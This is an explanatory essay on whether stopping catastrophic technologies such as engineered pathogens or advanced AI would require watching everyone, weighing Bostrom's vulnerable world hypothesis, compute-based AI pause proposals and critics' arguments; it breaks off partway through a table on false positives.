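# Does preventing dangerous technology require ubiquitous surveillance?

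## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Ubiquitous surveillance means the continuous monitoring of a whole population, as opposed to suspects or particular places. Governments have usually defended surveillance as a tool against crime, espionage and terrorism. Since about 2000, some technologists and philosophers have discussed a different justification. If a future technology allowed almost anyone to cause a catastrophe, and nobody could keep the means out of people's hands, a society might survive only by watching all its members closely enough to intervene in time. The most common examples are engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence (AI).

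The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. The argument has since entered debates over AI policy, including whether to impose an AI pause, which is an enforced halt to or cap on the development of more capable AI. Opponents say that a lasting pause would end in a police state. Supporters answer that governments could enforce a pause by regulating a few chip factories and data centres.

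### Four premises and a conclusion

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Some technology will make a civilization-scale catastrophe possible.
2. The technology will be cheap to use and easy to copy.
3. Some people will misuse it, and the threat of punishment will not deter them.
4. Nobody will be able to withhold the inputs that misuse requires.
5. So only watching everyone will stop it.

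Line 5 concerns what prevention would take. A person could accept all five lines and still prefer to live with the danger.

Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, so he does not assert premise 1 outright, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. Many opponents of an AI pause dispute the premise for AI because they think the evidence that advanced AI would be catastrophic is too weak to justify drastic measures.

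How cheap and easy the technology must be for premise 2 to hold depends on how much harm a single use does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If such teams could each make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years. In the AI debate, the dispute over premise 2 is largely about how long building a leading AI model will remain far beyond an individual's budget.

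Premise 3 rests on what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the small share of people who would destroy civilization even if it meant great harm to themselves. He finds it plausible that this share is more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He bases the figure on his judgement about the variety of human motives and offers no count. Theaim of destroying civilization also fits AI less well than bombs or germs, because most people who would break a ban on advanced AI would presumably want money or military advantage and would not believe they were endangering anyone. There may be many more of them than there are people who want to destroy the world, but fines, prison and sanctions can deter them. Anyone who argues that a ban would be good enough even if some people broke it is disputing premise 3, or at least the assumption that a single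 breach is fatal.

Defenders of limits on AI mainly dispute premise 4. Bostrom thinks that restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats, but fails when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients or when the ingredients are already everywhere by the time someone has the dangerous idea. The main disagreement is over whether AI is such a case. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine technical controls, hardware tracing and legal rules to block dangerous AI projects by restricting their access to computing power. If such a scheme can work, premise 4 is false for AI and the conclusion does not follow. Opponents of a pause reply that even if premise 4 is false today, it will become true as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve.

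The step from the premises to line 5 needs two further assumptions. The first is that no adequate defence exists, such as a timely vaccine. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends once protective technology can keep the damage acceptable at reasonable cost. The second assumption, on which critics of total surveillance concentrate, is that watching everyone would succeed. They can accept all four premises and still object that the watchers would miss things, or that the power to watch everyone would itself cause a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent.

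Opponents of an AI pause mostly don't dispute the inference, but use it to argue against prevention. They say that if permanently stopping a technology would take a police state, and a police state is intolerable, then trying to stop it is a mistake. People with opposite recommendations therefore use the same reasoning.

### Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Most of these steps appeared nearly two decades before Bostrom's paper, in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, while biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity.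 Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would need no large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, which amounts to premises 2 and 4. The products of these technologies could also copy themselves, so a small release might grow into a large disaster.

Joy considered defensive technology but rejected it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy feared that it would end up attacking the biosphere itself. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called relinquishment. By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological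 and chemical weapons.

Joy acknowledged that inspectors would have to examine ordinary business on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, because the new technologies cannot be neatly divided into commercial and military uses. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues where necessary.

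This remedy fits the diagnosis poorly. If knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction, laboratory inspections will not find someone who has it and works at home. Relinquishment would have to come earlier, by preventing the research itself, and critics focused on that. Within weeks the futurist Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy should have spelled out how past authorities restricted knowledge: book burning, bans on reading dangerous ideas, and state control of science.

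The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, is the better-known opponent. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed about how much technology to give up. He argued that the general trend towards miniaturization leads to nanotechnology, and that many separate projects pursue it for different reasons. Abandoning whole fields, he thought, would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists would agree, for example, not to build physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment, or would build replicators that must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. His plan also included regulators, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

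Kurzweil (2004) makes the claim about totalitarianism in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, not in that first reply. He wrote that stopping genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was "not feasible, at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". He says this in passing and does not describe what the totalitarian system would have to do. The support for the claim has to come from his point about the number of separate projects. With no central programme to shut down, a government would have to look everywhere.

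Kurzweil preferred to develop defences quickly, and he cited computer viruses as evidence for this approach. He argued that defenders had kept viruses largely under control because the relevant knowledge was widely available to them. In 2000 he answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thought this strengthened his case, since people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. But antivirus software improved over years of attacks that its makers and users survived, and a defence against the kind of technology described in premise 1 might have to work the first time.

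### Whom the authorities watch

Kurzweil approved of police surveillance but considered enforcing broad bans totalitarian. These views are consistent because "surveillance" covers very different arrangements. It helps to sort them by whom the authorities watch.

| Whom the authorities watch | Example from biology | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of a scarce input | Companies that make DNA to order | Companies that make advanced AI chips |
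| Large buyers and facilities | High-risk laboratories and their staff | Data centres and the developers that use them |
| Every owner of a device | Anyone with a DNA synthesis machine | Anyone with a capable computer |
| Every person at all times | Everyone | Everyone |

Oversight of producers depends on a chokepoint, a scarce input that few suppliers hold. A government can use the chokepoint to limit a technology without watching its users. Bostrom gives the example of DNA synthesis, which a few closely monitored companies could provide as a service so that members of the public would not own the machines. He also suggests background checks for workers in some laboratories, which count as oversight of facilities. He presents both measures as partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

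Monitoring every device owner means observing what people do on their own machines, which engineers call endpoint monitoring. It reaches into homes and extends observation from the staff of certain organisations to most of the adult population. A further step is to monitor every person at all times. The standard example is Bostrom's high-tech panopticon, in which everyone wears a device that records video and sound for computers to analyse in real time.

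The location of surveillance equipment does not always show who is being watched. Kurzweil mentioned that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting on a substantial flow of telephone calls. Such a system might need machines in only a few buildings, but it monitors the callers. Similarly, a data centre operator that tells a regulator how many chips it runs discloses information about itself, while one that passes on everything its customers type puts them under surveillance, even though the inspector visits the same building in both cases.

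Much of the argument over AI comes from people using one word for different rows of this table. Opponents of a pause who predict surveillance generally mean monitoring of device owners or of everyone, while supporters who concede that a pause needs monitoring generally mean monitoring of chip makers and data centres. Both could be right about the arrangement they have in mind. They disagree about whether oversight of producers and facilities would be enough, and for how long. Joy's proposal shows how easily the distinction can be lost, since it starts with treaties and the inspection of facilities and extends to cyberspace a few sentences later.

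### How AI models are built and used

AI's place in the table depends on what it takes to make a model and what it takes to use one. Developers make a model by training it, which means running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on a very large body of data. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to compute a response to a request.

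Both activities consume compute, or computing power. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A specialised AI chip, a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel, does roughly 10^15 of them per second. One such chip would need about 3,000 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 20,000 of them, working perfectly, would need about two months. A laptop doing 10^12 operations per second would need about three million years. A developer who wants to train a leading model therefore needs a great many specialised chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide.

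Running a model takes far less computation than training it. A common rule of thumb puts training at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, and running at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing a thousand-token answer with it takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or one thirty-billionth as much. The same laptop could do that in a few minutes if it had enough memory to hold the model. A single user running one copy does not need a data centre, though running thousands of copies at once, or letting a model reason at length before it answers, still takes powerful hardware.

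That gap matters because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) found that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once the weights are on many private computers, a developer has no practical way to recall them. Oversight of data centres can still prevent the training of new models, but only endpoint monitoring would show how people use a model that has already been released.

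Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, weakens the regulator's control more slowly. If, for illustration, better methods halve the compute requirement every year, then after ten years it has fallen about a thousandfold, and a result that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^23. A two-month job that once needed twenty thousand chips would then need only twenty of the same chips, which fit in an ordinary office.

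## Bostrom's case for surveillance in a vulnerable world

Joy and Kurzweil argued about particular technologies, but Bostrom asks more generally whether a civilization that keeps inventing things, and polices itself about as well as ours does, should expect to survive its inventions. He starts with a metaphor and an imaginary history before giving definitions.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity hasn't drawn one yet because of luck, not careful technology policy. Nobody can put a ball back. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually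 draw it.

Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude model of research. The colour of a ball drawn from a plain urn is a complete surprise, whereas scientists often have some idea of what they will find. He suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, elastic bands that pull some balls out after others, and a jostling crowd instead of a single hand. One could add that drawing a white ball sometimes lightens a dark one still in the urn. For example, a faster way of making vaccines would make some future pathogens less dangerous.

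Bostrom uses an alternative history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and considers what Szilard and the American government could have done about it.

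Szilard might try secrecy first, but few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, which would spread the idea. He could warn President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein's help, as he did in reality, and the government could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The physicists who lost their jobs would then try to guess the secret, and some would guess right. Others would leak it, spies would steal it, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

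The government could next try to remove the ingredients, but civilization can't do without metal. After a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept a ban on glass and the seizure of batteries, but pieces of glass would still lie everywhere. In the optimistic scenario, the authorities would end up relying on severe penalties for possession, enforced through paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic scenario, order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could assemble another bomb.

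The story makes a strong case that the world has few nuclear powers partly because of a fact of physics that nobody chose. It can't show how often other dangerous technologies will lack a similar physical barrier. Bostrom doesn't estimate how many black balls are in the urn, and nothing in the story refutes the view that destruction on this scale will nearly always require rare materials or a large organisation.

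### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis, in Bostrom's exact version, is conditional. Continued technological development will at some point make devastation "extremely likely" if the world stays in, or too close to, what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and three features define it:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act. Well-run states try to prevent murder, for example, and people still commit it.
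2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when the stakes are high and vital security interests are involved.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom extends the idea to states' imperfect control over individuals. This imperfect control is tolerable while a murderer can kill only a few people. He worries that technology could let a murderer kill more people without also improving policing.

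Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, Bostrom puts this at more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. During the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

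Bostrom sets his threshold for catastrophe below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The rest of the definition is less precise, since it doesn't give a probability for "extremely likely" or a date for "at some point." A claim about all future technology is easier to believe than one about the next fifty years, but it gives a government less guidance. Someone could fully accept the hypothesis and still think the first black ball is centuries away.

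### Four types of vulnerability

A civilization can be vulnerable in several ways, and watching the population would help with only some of them.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Illustration | What watching the population would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Possibly the only way to stop them in time |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive means | "Safe first strike" | Unclear, and it could make matters worse |
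| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from an act that does slight damage | "Worse global warming" | Usually little |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental devastation | "Surprising strangelets" | Nothing directly |

In "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear-armed submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each superpower could then have destroyed the other's arsenal by attacking first, and fear that the other would do so might have started a war. Because the danger comes from governments, a government's surveillance of its own citizens would not remove it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on effective domestic control, through taxation, conscription and propaganda, and thinks more surveillance is as likely as not to make this type of vulnerability worse.

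In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it actually is, so ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Because dangerous emissions take time to build up, the authorities can penalise polluters afterwards, and a few who escape make no difference. Other Type-2b cases might require closer surveillance, such as an invention that made it much easier for criminal gangs to expand.

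Type-0 covers accidents that better coordination would not have averted. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this near zero, but Bostrom points out that calculations can contain mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

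Type-1 vulnerabilities are different because the danger comes from private individuals whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter, and the authorities have to stop each of them before they act. The case for ubiquitous surveillance depends almost entirely on this type.

Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create a "safe first strike" situation. In a footnote he adds the example of a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Both are Type-2a cases. For these he recommends stronger global governance and doubts that domestic surveillance would help. AI would fit the Type-1 argument only if individuals or small groups could build or run a devastating system by themselves.

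### Why he thinks lesser remedies fall short

Bostrom reaches surveillance by elimination. He lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He then argues that neither of the first two is a general solution.

Giving up technology altogether would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he would discourage particular lines of work, such as research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to a bomb. More broadly, he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective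 ones so that the protection comes first. Even a month's delay could matter if each month without a defence carries a significant risk. But delay won't solve the problem permanently if the defence is much harder to build than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives would reduce the danger less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, rather than by half, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If an average person becomes able to kill at least a million people, he thinks the number is roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. In a distribution like this, called log-uniform, each tenfold step has the same probability.

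Suppose that the residual has 8,000 members, that all of them act, and that their victims don't overlap. If each could kill a million people, about 1,200 attackers would be enough to reach the 15% threshold. If each could kill a hundred million, 12 would be enough. Cutting the residual to 4,000 would still leave enough attackers in either case. The cut would matter only if reaching the threshold took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers.

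Bostrom doesn't show a calculation, but a simple one reproduces his range. If *R* is the size of the residual, and the number of attackers needed for devastation is log-uniform from one up to some figure above *R*, then the probability that *R* attackers are enough is proportional to log *R*. Halving the residual makes it proportional to log (*R*/2), so the risk falls by a fraction log 2 ÷ log *R*. That fraction is 0.30 ÷ 3.90, or about 8%, for a residual of 8,000, 10% for a residual of a thousand, and 5% for a residual of a million.

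This result depends heavily on the log-uniform assumption. If the number of attackers needed were equally likely to be anything from 1 to 8,000, halving the residual would halve the risk. The log-uniform assumption gives much more weight to technologies that require only a handful of attackers, or just one. Bostrom's only defence of it is that how destructive a new technology would be is highly uncertain. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter restatement from 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe leave out the percentages and conclude that the risk would fall significantly only if the residual almost disappeared worldwide.

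Changing motives could do more against some other types of vulnerability. A "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between governments that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, and persuading a few governments is easier than persuading every potential mass murderer. Bostrom is again pessimistic about changing motives in Type-2b cases, because he suspects that a gain of less than 1% of income would tempt half of the world's population into a slightly harmful act.

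Bostrom next considers more specific countermeasures. Secrecy might work for a while. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can order that an invention stay secret, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapon design classified from the moment anyone produces it. But American agencies failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, and no censor can prevent someone abroad from making the same discovery. Withholding materials fails when they are already widely available. Deterrence doesn't stop people who don't mind being caught, even if the police catch every one of them. Greater caution by one laboratory or government does little good if others go ahead.

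Bostrom argues that the remaining option, surveillance with the power to intervene, would not be enough in one country alone. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. He compares it to a state that shelters pirates or terrorists because it cannot control its own territory. Stabilizing the worst Type-1 cases would therefore take extremely effective policing within states and a global authority able to make every state provide it.

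Bostrom's argument by elimination depends on a high standard. He asks whether each remedy would work as a general solution, against whatever black ball might come out of the urn. Most of the remedies clearly fail that test, but they might still work against a particular technology, and several together might succeed where each fails alone. Someone worried about one danger, with known ingredients and known suppliers, doesn't need a general solution.

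### The high-tech panopticon and its cost

Bostrom says that how well the police could intercept an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from innocent activity. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. He sketches the high-tech panopticon to show what a very intensive surveillance system might look like.

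In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other signs. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the full range of uses for such a system.

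The sketch includes privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized recording of anything suspicious, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. In a more limited version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag.

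Encryption would not protect people from such a system, because the cameras would capture what they type and what appears on their screens. This amounts to monitoring every device, including computers that have never been online.

Bostrom doesn't estimate what the panopticon would cost, but he writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP at market exchange rates was $85.8 trillion in 2018, according to World Bank data reported by the World Economic Forum (2019), so the share would have been about 1.3%, somewhat more than Bostrom's figure.

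His statement holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The World Bank estimated the world economy at $133 trillion in 2019 on this measure, which makes the share about 0.8%. Today the claim also holds at market exchange rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects 2026 world output at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, so $140 for each of about 8.3 billion people would be 0.9% or 0.5% of output. Inflation accounts for part of the change, since the $140 is in older dollars.

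The difference between 0.8% and 1.3% doesn't affect the argument, but the burden would be far more unequal than a world average suggests. In a country that produces $1,000 per person per year, $140 is 14% of output. Poor countries could not pay that, and because a single uncovered country could be fatal, richer ones would have to pay for them. Bostrom also suggests that at $140 the system would probably save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons, though he gives no figures for these savings.

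He thinks a government might arrive at such a system gradually, as people accept one convenient form of monitoring after another, or build one quickly after a disaster. He expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### How few could slip through

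A simple formula shows how reliable the police would have to be. The number of attacks that succeed should be, on average:

expected successes = people capable × share willing × share not intercepted

If all eight billion people could use a dangerous technology, and Bostrom's figure of one in a million were willing to, there would be 8,000 attempts. The police would have to stop more than 99.9875% of those attempts to keep the expected number of successes below one.

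Even that would be poor protection if a single success were fatal. When the expected number of independent successes is one, the chance of at least one is about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom and van der Merwe don't do this calculation, but they also conclude that if the technology is destructive and easy enough, even one person evading the system is "completely unacceptable".

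The requirement falls quickly when fewer people are capable:

| People capable | Expected attempts, at one in a million | Share the police must stop to keep expected successes below one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | more than 99.98% |
| 100 million | 100 | more than 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | none |

If only 100,000 specialists could use a technology to cause mass destruction, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that any of them wanted to. Anything that keeps the number of capable people small, such as a scarce input or a skill that takes years to learn, therefore removes most of the need to watch everybody else. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first years of a new technology, when using it may still require special equipment and training. Screening staff more closely in a particular type of laboratory could make a real difference until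 the technology becomes easy enough for the general public to use.

The last row needs some caution because the formula treats willingness and capability as unrelated. People who want to kill millions have a reason to get the training, so they might make up more than one in a million specialists, and screening exists partly to keep them out.

The damage each attack can do also matters. If a successful attacker could kill at most a million people, deaths would reach 15% of the world's population only after 1,200 successes. The police could then miss almost 15% of the 8,000 attempts and still keep the total just below Bostrom's threshold, although more than a billion people would have died. Preventing devastation requires near-perfect interception when one attack can devastate the world, but a less reliable system could prevent it when the weapons are less destructive, and every further improvement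 would save many lives.

Under the log-uniform assumption, stopping half of the attackers has the same effect as halving the residual. With 8,000 attackers, stopping half would remove only about 8% of the risk of devastation, stopping 90% about 26%, stopping 99% about 51%, and stopping 99.9% about 77%. If Bostrom's estimate for changing motives is right, moderately good surveillance is also a weak remedy, and most of the benefit comes from a level of reliability that no police force has ever achieved.

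### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that a government that waited until a black ball came into view would have time to build the panopticon. A leading laboratory might publish a result in *Science*, and within days a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case the authorities would have only days or even hours to respond. A system of surveillance and response would take many years to build, on top of the years needed to win political support.

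International agreement would be even slower. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger and that giving up most of their weapons would greatly reduce it. After decades of effort, they had disarmed only to a limited extent. Bostrom concedes that a more frightening technology might produce more determination, but he calls that shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization.

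Bostrom proposes, as a compromise, building the capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid intervention in advance but at first using it far below its full extent. By his definition, the world would then already have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because states would have the power to stop almost any act even if they held back from using it.

Bostrom acknowledges that ubiquitous surveillance risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which the machinery of a police state is already in place for a government to use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and they would be available to any later government that panicked or wanted to misuse them.

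One of Bostrom's two replies is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information the task requires. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system effective and hard to abuse, but leaves open how likely that is in practice. He also grants that a well-designed system might inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards.

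The other reply is that refusing to build a careful system may not reduce the risk of totalitarianism. A frightened government might build a much worse one during a crisis, and a project begun in calmer times could prevent that. This is plausible if a crisis is coming, but if none comes, the world will have taken on the danger of a standby panopticon with ordinary crime prevention as the only benefit.

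A standby system would also cause most of the change in how people live before anyone activated it. If the warning may be as short as a few hours, people must already have tags around their necks or cameras in their homes, the network must already work, and someone must already have tested it on real behaviour. Critics of the paper have mainly disputed whether the full system would work and whether it would do more harm than the attacks it prevented.

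### What he leaves undecided

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He says the hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that others may outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

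Bostrom also lists reasons against surveillance and global governance. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help majorities impose their views on every part of life, and make people timid because everything they do is on record. A bad world government might also be impossible to remove. He says almost nothing about how much weight these reasons deserve, because he considers them well known. Bostrom and van der Merwe likewise offer "no judgment" on whether the reasons for these measures outweigh the reasons against them.

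Some readers have nevertheless taken the paper as a recommendation, which its layout makes partly understandable. It opens with a box of policy implications, one of which is that a general capacity to deal with inventions that give everyone the means of mass destruction would require ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author cites that passage as proof that Bostrom explicitly advocates such a system for anyone who believes that these black balls exist. The passage states what a general capacity would require, but this doesn't imply that having the capacity would justify the surveillance, and the body of the paper leaves that question open.

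The argument also supports only the power to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that nearly everyone condemns, which is narrower than surveillance in general. The hypothesis gives no reason to use that power against tax evasion or unpopular opinions. But Bostrom doesn't make democratic control a condition of success. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient.

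He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. For biotechnology, these include tracking key materials and equipment, requiring suppliers to know who their customers are, and protecting whistleblowers. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess the suitability of staff with access to them. He criticizes the existing rules because they differ between countries, which lets a determined person look for the laxest, and because they focus on physical samples when the greater danger increasingly lies in information and technique. Targeted measures would not require most people to give up any privacy, but he warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may protect only for a time.

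## The case that total surveillance would fail or do more harm

### How many people would want to do it

Bostrom's argument assumes that there are people who want to destroy civilization and could do it. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) doubts that there are many. Terrorists usually use violence to achieve some other goal, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that want destruction for its own sake won't bargain, but they are much rarer, and Brewer expects them to be worse connected and less competent. Fewer still would have the knowledge and means to destroy civilization.

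The same essay argues that global catastrophes keep not happening, even though doing something terrible already looks fairly feasible and some people would like to. Either such attacks are harder, the people who want them are less capable, or existing precautions work better than most people suppose. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubts that technology is making scenarios like "easy nukes" more likely.

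Bostrom can reply that a tiny fraction of humanity is enough. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. He notes that hackers have already disabled vital city services for ransom, though he grants that far fewer people would set off a nuclear weapon. He expects a first successful attack to give other people the idea. He also has the real examples of al-Qaeda and the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. But Aum also supports the critics' case, because it recruited trained scientists and still failed to make a working biological weapon. It killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with nerve gas instead.

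*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes surveillance, but it also shows that a clean record is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose people have made a billion inventions and discoveries, none of them a black ball. That record is more likely than not only if the risk was below about 0.007% per 100,000 inventions. But the rate of invention is growing, and in 200 years people might make three billion inventions a year. At 0.007% per 100,000, civilization would have about a 12% chance of surviving a single year. The 0.007% is an upper limit and the true risk could be zero, so the calculation gives no reason to expect disaster, but it does show that past safety can't rule one out.

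In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage. He expects people to discover some eventually, but doubts that anybody can prove it. He observes that a few decades before Hiroshima, it would have sounded impossible that two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when somebody brought them together in the right way. He suspects that opinions on the question depend on training, because physicists and chemists spend years learning how much potential is hidden in matter and most economists don't.

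Brewer also questions whether dangerous capabilities must keep getting easier to acquire. Governments could confine some research to their own laboratories, restrict what scientists publish, or control materials, as they have done with some success for nuclear weapons. None of these is the general solution that Bostrom wants, but Brewer's argument only requires measures that deal with the likely dangers and have fewer drawbacks than a panopticon.

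### Finding 8,000 plotters among eight billion people

Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among the world's eight billion people, as Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies. Suppose also that a monitoring system identifies 99% of them in a year and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | about 8 billion |
| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
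| Missed or left alone | 80 | about 7.99 billion |

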